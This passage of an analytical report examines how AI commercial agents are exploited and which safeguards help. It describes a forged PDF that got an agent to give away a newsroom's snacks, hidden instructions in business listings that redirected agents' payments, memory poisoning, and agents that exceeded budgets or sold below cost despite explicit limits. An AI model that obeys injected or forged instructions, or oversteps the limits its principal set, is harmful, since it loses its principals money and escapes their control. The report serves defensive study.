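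A shop that gives away its stock is certain to lose money on it, but these losses had the form of neither a Dutch book nor a money pump. The agents had false beliefs about who was in charge, and obeying the board might have been right if it had been real. An agent with coherent probabilities could make the same mistake, much as a sensible buyer can overpay for a van with a wound-back odometer. The journalists also knew that the documents were fake, while the agents did not.

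Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the model lost track of its goals because the long conversations had filled its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. They also said the model had fewer safeguards than Anthropic's public models. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that a later version was really good at a single task but became "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred requests at once. Anthropic had invited the journalists to look for weaknesses, so the trial can't show how often an ordinary shop would have such customers.

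Researchers can use simulations to try the same deception on many models. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Microsoft, built a market in which customers' agents deal with agents for restaurants or contractors. Each customer's agent had to find the business that offered everything the customer wanted at the lowest price. In one experiment, some businesses put invented awards or reviews, false warnings about competitors, or hidden instructions to customers' agents in their descriptions.

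Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no weakness to these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the more forceful hidden instructions. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B did much worse. Hidden instructions often redirected all of their payments to the deceptive business, and invented awards and reviews were enough to make the two smaller models pay such businesses more.

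Sonnet 4.5 did best in the simulation, but the same model gave away a newsroom's snacks because of a forged PDF. The two tests differed in many ways, but it seems especially important that the deceptive restaurants used a fixed text, while the journalists could read each reply and try something else the next day. Resisting a fixed list of tricks is weak evidence that an agent can withstand a person who keeps trying.

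### Bargaining with a weaker model

An agent can also lose money in an honest negotiation. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in second-hand goods for which the company recruited 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees again. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

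Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market with the same employees and goods, but with only simulated deals. In two of the four versions, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and less capable model.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
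| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Deals completed per person | About two more |

The median item cost $12, so these differences are substantial. The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and for $65 when Opus did. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose their own deals, so the estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

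Employees didn't seem to notice the difference. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku. That difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few people, the survey could also have missed a real preference for Opus.

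Opus made all the deals that people carried out, so nobody lost money by having the weaker model, Haiku. The simulated prices show what Haiku's users would have lost compared with a realistic alternative. None of these losses required inconsistent preferences. If someone could have bought the bike for $38 in one market and sold it for $65 in another, they would have made $27 through ordinary arbitrage.

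Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its prices. Fair prices also didn't guarantee useful purchases. After an interview of less than ten minutes, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Anthropic describes the experiment as a pilot with volunteers, in a market that wasn't especially competitive.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a similar pattern in simulated negotiations over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses. They gave both agents the retail price, and also gave the buyer's agent its user's budget and the seller's agent an estimate of the wholesale cost. Compared with DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, weaker models paid about 1% to 2% more when buying from DeepSeek-R1 and received about 7% to 14% less when selling to it.

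The second range understates the damage to sellers because it measures prices, not profits. A seller who paid $80 for a product and gets $86 instead of $100 loses 14% of the price but 70% of the profit.

Some agents also broke explicit limits. Qwen2.5-7B, the worst of the nine models in the main test, exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases and sold below cost in about 8%. When the buyer's budget was below cost, it sold below cost in almost 18.5% of cases. Stronger models did better, but GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini still exceeded the budget in 2% to 3% of cases.

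A sale below cost is a sure loss if the seller must pay that cost. Unlike Claudius with its cubes, these sellers had the cost in their instructions, along with an order not to sell below it. Their sales below cost weren't Dutch books, because the agents failed to follow a rule, and that failure doesn't require any conflict among their probabilities or preferences.

Some buyers with generous budgets told the seller how much they could spend when asked, then agreed to pay more than the retail price. For example, a buyer with $1,200 to spend on a $1,000 laptop might pay $1,100. As in the story of the dean and the job candidate, the seller needed to know only what the other side would accept. But the buyer's willingness to pay $1,100 doesn't conflict with its other preferences, so the seller can't lead it through a cycle of trades that loses it money.

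Even without such mistakes, a larger budget made agents bargain less. Across budget levels, the gap between the highest and lowest average discounts was nearly nine percentage points. Zhu and colleagues did little to improve their prompts because they wanted to see how the models behave with minimal guidance. A careful developer might get better results. Their weaker models were also old or small, but *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that exploitable biases persist in more capable models in bargaining games.

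### The first offer and the top row

In the simulated market of Bansal and colleagues, agents usually accepted the first proposal they received and rarely chose the third. They chose the first between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, with GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 reaching 100% in some tests. GPT-4.1 compared offers the most, but it still chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by improving its offer.

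Taking the first offer costs a customer nothing if the later ones are no better. To measure how well the agents served their customers, Bansal and colleagues used the formula

Utility = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the business provides everything the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. They set the value at twice the average price of the order. If a meal typically costs $10, buying it for $10 from the right restaurant gives the customer a utility of 10. Buying it for $10 from a restaurant without the outdoor seating she asked for gives her −10.

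By this measure, longer lists of search results made customers worse off. When agents received 100 results instead of three, total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. The researchers had set GPT-5 to minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better. They suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, some of which then make the first proposal. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of early offers from that of having more text to process.

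A product's position on a page can matter as much as the timing of an offer. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had agents choose from eight products in two rows of a mock online shop. In some tests the products were identical except that one was cheaper. When the discount was 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick the cheaper product more than 63% of the time, and GPT-4o failed more than 25% of the time. Errors were less frequent with newer models and larger discounts. In other tests one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick it 28.7% of the time.

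Missing a 1% discount on a $40 purchase costs only 40 cents. The effect of the product's position could be more expensive. To estimate it, Allouah and colleagues randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, and fitted a model in which a product's appeal falls with the logarithm of its price and rises by a fixed amount if it is in the top row. The price increase that exactly cancels the advantage of the top row is then

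e^(effect of the top row ÷ effect of price) − 1.

For GPT-4.1 the two effects were 1.045 and 1.612, which gives an increase of about 91%. The increase was about 113% for Claude Sonnet 4 and only 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures come from averages over many choices, so they don't mean an agent would reliably pay double for whatever is at the top of the page. But a seller with a good position could raise its price considerably before losing these customers.

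Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Telling them to prioritise price as well made them more sensitive to price, but some of the position effect remained. Sellers could also gain by rewriting a product's description. When a second AI model did this for one product to appeal to the agents, without inventing any features, the product's market share rose by about 3 to 6 percentage points on average. Most of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

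An agent that picks product A when A is at the top of the page and product B when B is at the top could in principle be money-pumped. A shop could sell it A, rearrange the page, and charge a small fee to exchange A for B, then rearrange the page again and charge to exchange B for A. The experiment did not test this, since each agent chose only once, and an agent might refuse to exchange something it had just bought. A shop that controls the page could profit more easily by putting its most expensive product in the position the agent tends to choose.

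However, a seller can't rely on any one position for long. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Newer models have since replaced most of the models tested, so the exact percentages are out of date. The mock shop also left out much of real shopping, such as detailed product pages.

### When sellers respond to the assistants

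Most of these experiments kept the market fixed while they measured what an agent did. In a real market, sellers who lose money to good shopping assistants will change their prices. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated this in a rental-car market, using language models as the renters, the assistants and the six sellers.

The sellers advertised cars for about $70 a day, less than the $80 the cars cost them, and made up the difference with two charges. One was a refuelling charge of up to $15, which a renter could avoid only by filling the tank. The other was a charge of up to $12 for an optional extra, which sellers selected in advance and renters could cancel online before a deadline. Renters without an assistant cancelled the extra in time in 36% of rentals. An assistant that could cancel on their behalf raised this to 97%, and one that could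 only give advice raised it to 93%.

Huang and Xiao gave half of the renters in their study an assistant and compared markets where the sellers could respond with markets where they couldn't. The renters mostly read the terms but then failed to act on them. Paying a charge that one could have cancelled is a loss, but it isn't a Dutch book.

| | Sellers can't respond | Sellers respond |
|---|---|---|
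| Daily saving for renters with an assistant that can act | $13.70 | $8.70 |

The sellers raised their advertised rates by $4.40 a day on average and reduced the charges, and recovered about half of the revenue they had lost from fees. Renters with assistants kept about two-thirds of their savings, or $8.70. Of that, $5 came from cheaper bills and $3.70 from getting a car at all, since renters who failed to book one had to spend $120 on taxis.

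Higher advertised rates could hurt people who have no assistant and still pay the charges. Huang and Xiao first used a simpler simulation to predict that these people would pay $3.60 more a day. When they ran the language-model market, the increase was $0.38, with a margin of error of $0.94, so they detected no extra burden.

That result pools two sets of markets. In the ten originally planned markets, renters without assistants paid $1.71 more, with a margin of error of $1.61. In twenty further markets, they paid $0.28 less, with a margin of error of $1.14. The paper includes this twenty-market replication in its results, but its discussion of validity describes the replication as still running. It is therefore too early to conclude that people without assistants are safe.

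The simulated renters also differed from real ones. They opened the terms on 82.5% of days, while in tracking studies at most 1% of online shoppers opened a licence agreement. On about one in six days without an assistant, the renter ended up with no car, often because it had used up its free hours without finishing a booking. People may fail this way less often, in which case assistants would save them less.

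Sellers who wanted to keep the charges could accept cancellations only by phone, which was more direct than changing their prices. When they did, the share of renters with assistants who cancelled in time fell to 13%.

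## Which exploitation patterns reduce a principal's value

A wholesaler uses many copies of one AI agent to trade coffee grinders. One copy buys grinders at $52, and another sells the same model at $48. A trader can buy a grinder from the selling copy and sell it to the buying copy. After this loop, the wholesaler has as many grinders as before and $4 less. If the trader repeats the loop 200 times a day, the wholesaler loses $800 a day. A limit of ten loops a day would cut the daily loss to $40.

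Each copy's trades can be sensible given its own valuations. Suppose the buying copy values a grinder at $53 and the selling copy values it at $47. Each records a gain of $1 on every trade, so a report that adds up their gains shows a profit of $400 on the day the wholesaler lost $800. The copies are in the same position as Christensen's couple, who disagree about the weather but share a bank account.

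### Four conditions for a costly pattern

The grinder loop is expensive because it meets four conditions, which a principal can check for any other pattern:

1. The trades bind, so the principal can't simply cancel them.
2. An exploiter can repeat the pattern, or use it on many copies of the agent.
3. An exploiter can find the pattern cheaply.
4. The loss is still there when the principal looks at its whole position and judges it by its own standard.

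The first three conditions affect the size of the expected harm, and the fourth determines whether there is any harm. These conditions come from reasoning like Bales's about who would bother to exploit an AI system, not from measured losses.

Trades between organisations usually do bind. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, point out that an organisation can't reverse such a deal alone. It needs the other side's cooperation, a dispute process or a court, all of which work at human speed. In their example, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, realises during the negotiations that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

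The grinder trader's search takes almost no effort, because he only has to ask two copies for a price. Dragonevskiy notes that anyone querying a deployed model can choose the language and format of the question. A trader can therefore rephrase a request until two answers differ. Reid and colleagues expect that organisations will often build their agents on the same few commercial models, so a discrepancy found in one firm's agent may also be exploitable in many other firms' agents.

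### When a loss serves the principal

Some trades look like exploitation in the accounts but are good for the principal because of its other commitments. Suppose the wholesaler has promised to sell a shop 100 grinders in March at $55 each. Grinders now cost $50, and the wholesaler pays $2 apiece for the right to buy them at $52 later. If the price stays at $50, it never uses this right, and the $200 looks wasted. But if the price rises to $70, the wholesaler makes $100 on the order instead of losing $1,500.

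Selling a grinder for $48 can also make sense when it cost $52. The buyer might be a café that orders $2,000 of coffee a month and would appreciate a discount. Or the grinder might be a loss-leader. If the average customer who buys one also buys beans that earn $10, the wholesaler makes $6 on the two together. But a trader who buys 200 grinders and no beans leaves it with an $800 loss, which is why shops often limit such offers to one per customer.

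An agent may also like trades that do its principal no good. If its developers rewarded it for completing deals, 200 loops of two deals each would count as 400 successes. The agent can't tell a loss-leader from a mistake by the prices alone, so the principal has to tell it which losses are acceptable and how large they may become.

### Prices and forecasts that disagree

Copies can quote different prices because they have different information. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes how news that changes an asset's value makes every existing quote out of date, so the first trader to reach one profits. If the manufacturer raises the price of a grinder to $60 at noon, a copy that updates its prices hourly may keep selling it at $48 until one o'clock. The wholesaler loses money, although this isn't exploitation in the classical sense, because the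 trader knows something that the selling copy doesn't.

Inconsistent forecasts do harm only when someone uses them to set a price or make a decision. In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) tested the effects of such use on 1,000 small artificial problems in which the correct probability can be calculated exactly. They asked Jev, the commercial model in Kato's audit, some questions in two forms. For one event with a probability of 0.694, Jev gave 0.84 when asked directly and 0.97 when asked to divide the probability between two options.

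If Jev traded $1 bets at these prices, an exploiter could buy one for 84 cents, sell one for 97 cents, and keep 13 cents whatever happened. An exploiter who knew the correct probability would do better to skip the purchase and only sell, which would earn about 28 cents on average. Jev would therefore lose more on average from the wrong forecast than from the inconsistent prices.

The difference between the two answers can also cost money when no one exploits it. Suppose a wrong decision costs $1 and passing the case to a person costs 10 cents. A program should decide for itself only if it is at least 90% sure. With an answer of 0.84 it passes the case on for 10 cents, but with 0.97 it decides for itself and loses about 31 cents on average. Under these costs, Chen and Li found that the form of the question changed the action in 32.8% of the cases where Jev gave valid answers to both forms.

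This is better evidence of harm than an arbitrage profit, because it concerns decisions that a business might automate. But the problems were artificial and the costs hypothetical. Someone whose software uses such a model could repeat the test with her own costs.

### Concessions that the agent never takes back

A customer spends $1,000 a month with the wholesaler and asks for 2% off. The agent agrees, because 2% is less than the wholesaler would lose if the customer left. The next month the customer treats the lower price as normal and asks for another 2%. After a year of monthly concessions, the customer pays $785 for the same goods. If the goods cost the wholesaler $800, the twelfth concession is the first that makes the sale lose money, but the earlier ones have already given away most of the profit.

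An agent can be exploited this way even if its preferences contain no cycle. Each concession may have been better than losing the customer that month, but the agent's mistake is to ignore how its answer affects the next request. The pattern is also easy to find, because the customer only has to ask again.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *SoK*, a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, that the most damaging campaigns are often cumulative. Each step in a series of exploitative negotiations can look plausible by itself. They base this on constructed scenarios as well as real incidents, so it doesn't establish how common the pattern is. The discounts in Project Vend show that an agent can make repeated concessions, but customers there didn't steadily negotiate one price down over a year.

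### Cycles, gaps and refused risks

An assistant compares internet plans on price, speed and length of contract, and switches to any plan that is better on two of the three. If there are three plans and each is beaten by another in this way, the assistant can keep switching among them in a circle. If it pays a $20 fee to switch each month, its owner loses $240 a year in fees. The providers don't have to plan this or even know about it.

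The loss meets the conditions only while nobody remembers the earlier switches. A note such as "we left this plan in May" might stop it, much as people in Chu and Chu's experiment stopped reversing their preferences once a trader had taken their money. To exploit the cycle on purpose, someone must also discover the assistant's rankings and offer all three plans. That is hardly worth the trouble for a single customer, but it may be if a million people use the same assistant.

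Incomplete preferences are less dangerous in this respect, because they permit losing swaps without requiring them, and Thornley's rule about refused options can rule those swaps out. The more likely problem is that the agent fails to act. An agent that can't rank a cheap supplier against a fast one may stay with the fast one even though the cheap one would save $300 and its principal would gladly wait the extra two days. The principal does have a preference here and can close the gap in the agent's by saying what a day's delay is worth. But some gaps are deliberate, such as those Thornley wants in agents so that they don't resist shutdown, and it would be a mistake to close one of those to save $300.

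An agent that refuses risks can also cost its principal money without making any bad trades. Suppose it considers each trade separately and turns down those with an even chance of gaining $200 or losing $100, because each has a 50% chance of a loss. Each trade is worth $50 on average. A firm that could make 100 such trades, each independent of the others, would gain $5,000 on average, and its chance of losing money overall would be less than one in a thousand.

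However, the principal should be sure that the trades are independent. Aldridge warns that agents built on the same model may make the same errors. If the agent has overestimated all 100 opportunities for the same reason, the firm is closer to making one large bet than 100 small ones. And if the principal is a person who needs the $100 for rent, refusing may be right.

Paying to avoid risks can be just as costly as refusing them. Imagine an agent that buys $3 of insurance with every $40 purchase, however unlikely the item is to break. If 1% of items break, the insurance is worth 40 cents, and the agent loses $2,600 over 1,000 purchases. This agent resembles the one in Bales's case of quasi-exploitation, which pays a fixed sum to avoid a risk of any size. It would be easy to exploit because online shops already offer such insurance at the checkout. By contrast, to profit from the Allais preferences,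 a trader would have to know about them and arrange a series of lotteries.

### Sellers who can rehearse

The Adversarial Offer requires a seller who predicts the buyer's choice and fills boxes based on that prediction. Few businesses make such offers, and an agent is safe from them if its principal forbids it to buy unknown contents. But sellers could also use prediction in ordinary negotiations. A seller with access to the same model as the agent could rehearse a negotiation 1,000 times, find that the agent usually agrees to pay $57 for a grinder, and ask the real agent for $57.

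This works whether the agent follows causal or evidential decision theory. The seller's estimate of the agent's limit doesn't have to be very accurate, since a seller who guesses too high can usually make a lower offer. A principal should therefore worry more about how easily others can learn the agent's limits than about which decision theory it follows. A firm can reduce the risk by keeping its instructions private and by getting quotes from several sellers, since a seller who has rehearsed a price of $57 is unlikely to get it if a competitor asks $52.

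### Larger losses that don't need inconsistency

If the wholesaler buys 200 grinders a day at $55 when another supplier charges $52, it loses $600 a day. That is less than 200 loops would cost, but 15 times as much as ten loops would. The supplier only has to ask for $55 from an agent that doesn't check other suppliers' prices, so it doesn't need to find any inconsistency.

Deception can be worse, because a single trade may be enough to cause a large loss. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that builds trust over time and breaks it when the stakes are highest. A supplier might deliver ten small orders on time, take payment for a large one and disappear. Coherent probabilities wouldn't protect the buyer, since ten good deliveries are real evidence that the next will arrive.

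A perfectly consistent agent can also serve the wrong goal. Suppose the wholesaler needs 400 filters and tells its agent to get the lowest price per filter. The agent buys 10,000 for $1 each instead of 400 for $1.50 each, and so spends $9,400 more than it had to.

The table below ranks the patterns by how much they are likely to cost an ordinary business. The ranking is a judgement, because the evidence comes from very different settings and some patterns are supported only by argument.

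| Pattern | When it costs a principal most | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayment | In frequent purchases without a second quote | Experiments with simulated and real purchases |
| Deception | When one large trade is final | Real losses in trials; simulated markets |
| Wrong goal, served coherently | When the agent has a large budget | Mostly reasoning |
| Different prices from different copies | When the copies both buy and sell | Measured differences in answers; reasoning about losses |
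| Inconsistent forecasts | When software acts on each answer | Measured forecasts; calculated decision costs |
| Concessions never taken back | In long relationships | Discounts in Project Vend; otherwise reasoning |
| Refused risks | When the principal could spread them | Reasoning |
| Preference cycles | When the agent keeps no record | Trades with people; reasoning about agents |
| Exploiters who predict the agent | When rehearsal reveals its highest price | Reasoning |
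| Incomplete preferences | When the agent leaves a poor choice in place | Reasoning |

Some principals may need a different order. A firm that lets 500 copies of an agent both buy and sell should put inconsistent prices first. Someone whose agent only books train tickets can ignore inconsistent prices, because she never sells tickets.

### What safeguards stop and what they cost

The simplest protection against the grinder loop is a single price list. If every copy buys and sells at $50, the trader makes nothing. But any mistake in the list affects every copy. If the market price rises to $53 before the wholesaler updates the list, twenty copies that each sell ten grinders in that time lose $600 between them. A single list also stops a copy from charging more where delivery is expensive, unless the wholesaler adds a rule for delivery costs.

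A gap between buying and selling prices allows the copies to disagree a little. For a single product, the wholesaler is safe from loops if no copy will pay more than any other copy will accept. If the copies' valuations range from $47 to $53, a margin of $3 on each side is enough, because the highest buying price and the lowest selling price are then both $50.

A dealer also needs the gap to cover losses to traders who know more, an idea Aldridge traces to a 1985 model by Glosten and Milgrom. Suppose a grinder will turn out to be worth either $55 or $45, with equal chances, and one trader in five knows which. The others buy or sell at random. If the grinder is worth $55, 60% of traders want to buy it, and if it is worth $45, only 40% do. An order to buy is therefore evidence of a high value, and the dealer should charge 0.6 × $55 + 0.4 × $45 = $51. For the same reason, it should pay only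 $49 when someone wants to sell. Even a coherent agent would lose money to the informed traders if it traded at $50 both ways. However, the gap loses the dealer business from people who would have paid $50.50.

Shared records help with cycles and concessions as well as loops. A copy that sees the past year's prices can tell that a customer has already had eleven discounts. But sharing everything risks revealing one customer's data to another, so Reid and colleagues advise firms to keep an agent's dealings with each counterparty separate. The wholesaler could share quantities and prices between copies but keep the conversations separate. It should also control who can write to the record, since Mao and colleagues warn that an attacker who plants false entries in an agent's memory can influence its later trades.

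A program uses such a record to check the wholesaler's net position before each trade. When the trader offers the buying copy a grinder for $52, the program adds the purchase to the other copies' trades. The wholesaler would be buying back for $52 what it has just sold for $48, so the program blocks the trade.

Aldridge recounts a 1993 study by Gode and Sunder in which computer traders made random bids, but a rule stopped them from trading at a loss. Their market allocated goods almost as efficiently as one with human traders, while random traders without the rule did much worse. The wholesaler has to base such a rule on its own valuation of a grinder, because both halves of the loop are profitable by the copies' separate valuations.

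The check can fail if two copies consult the record before either has entered its trade, so the program has to reserve stock and money while it decides. It may not detect that a "coffee starter kit" contains the grinder that another copy is buying. It will also block the loss-leader unless the principal has entered an exception. Mao and colleagues consider checking an action before carrying it out the most robust single defence against a corrupted agent, but note that the delay can be costly in fast markets.

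Spending limits work even if nobody understands the pattern, but they also block good trades. Suppose the wholesaler normally makes 100 purchases a day that earn it $2 each, and it enforces the limit of ten loops by allowing only ten purchases. The limit saves $760 on a day when the trader turns up, but it costs $180 in missed business every day. It is therefore worth having only if the trader turns up on at least about one day in four.

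A limit on purchases from any one trader would block fewer purchases, but the trader could get around it by opening more accounts. The limit also has to cover the whole firm, because if each of 20 pairs of copies has its own limit of ten loops, the trader can still take $800 a day. Reid and colleagues recommend hard caps on how fast agents act and how much they consume in total, but admit that the thresholds aren't easy to choose.

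A coherence audit compares an agent's answers to related questions. Asking both copies for a price would reveal the $4 difference in seconds. An audit would reveal less of a forecaster's error. In the example where Jev gave 0.84 and 0.97, the answers are off by 0.21 on average, but an auditor who knows only that they differ by 0.13 can infer an average error of at least 0.065. Across the four systems that Chen and Li tested, disagreement between answers revealed only 11% to 52% of the error.

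Relying only on an audit can also lead a buyer to choose the less accurate model. Kev, another model in the study, was more accurate than Jev overall, but its probabilities for an event and its opposite missed a total of 1 by an average of 0.51, compared with 0.09 for Jev. Audits are most useful for agents that quote prices to outsiders, where inconsistent prices are themselves the danger. Asking several copies of a model to check one another is a poor substitute for testing accuracy, because it multiplies the computation needed and, as Mao and colleagues point out, fails if the copies share a flaw.

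Human approval can catch things that a program has no rule for, such as 10,000 filters. Reid and colleagues recommend it for irreversible or high-value transactions and accept that it makes the system slower and harder to expand. In the grinder case, an approval threshold of $500 would miss every trade. Reviewing all 400 trades at a minute each would take one person almost seven hours. Asking for approval only when a trader sells back something he has just bought, or when a price falls below cost, would take less time.

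A clearance period, during which either side can still cancel, would give her time to answer. Reid and colleagues suggest that marketplaces provide one, since a single firm can't impose it on its counterparties. It could have allowed the company that bought servers above its new limit to cancel the purchase. The supplier has to hold the goods during this period without knowing whether the sale will go through, and will probably charge for that.
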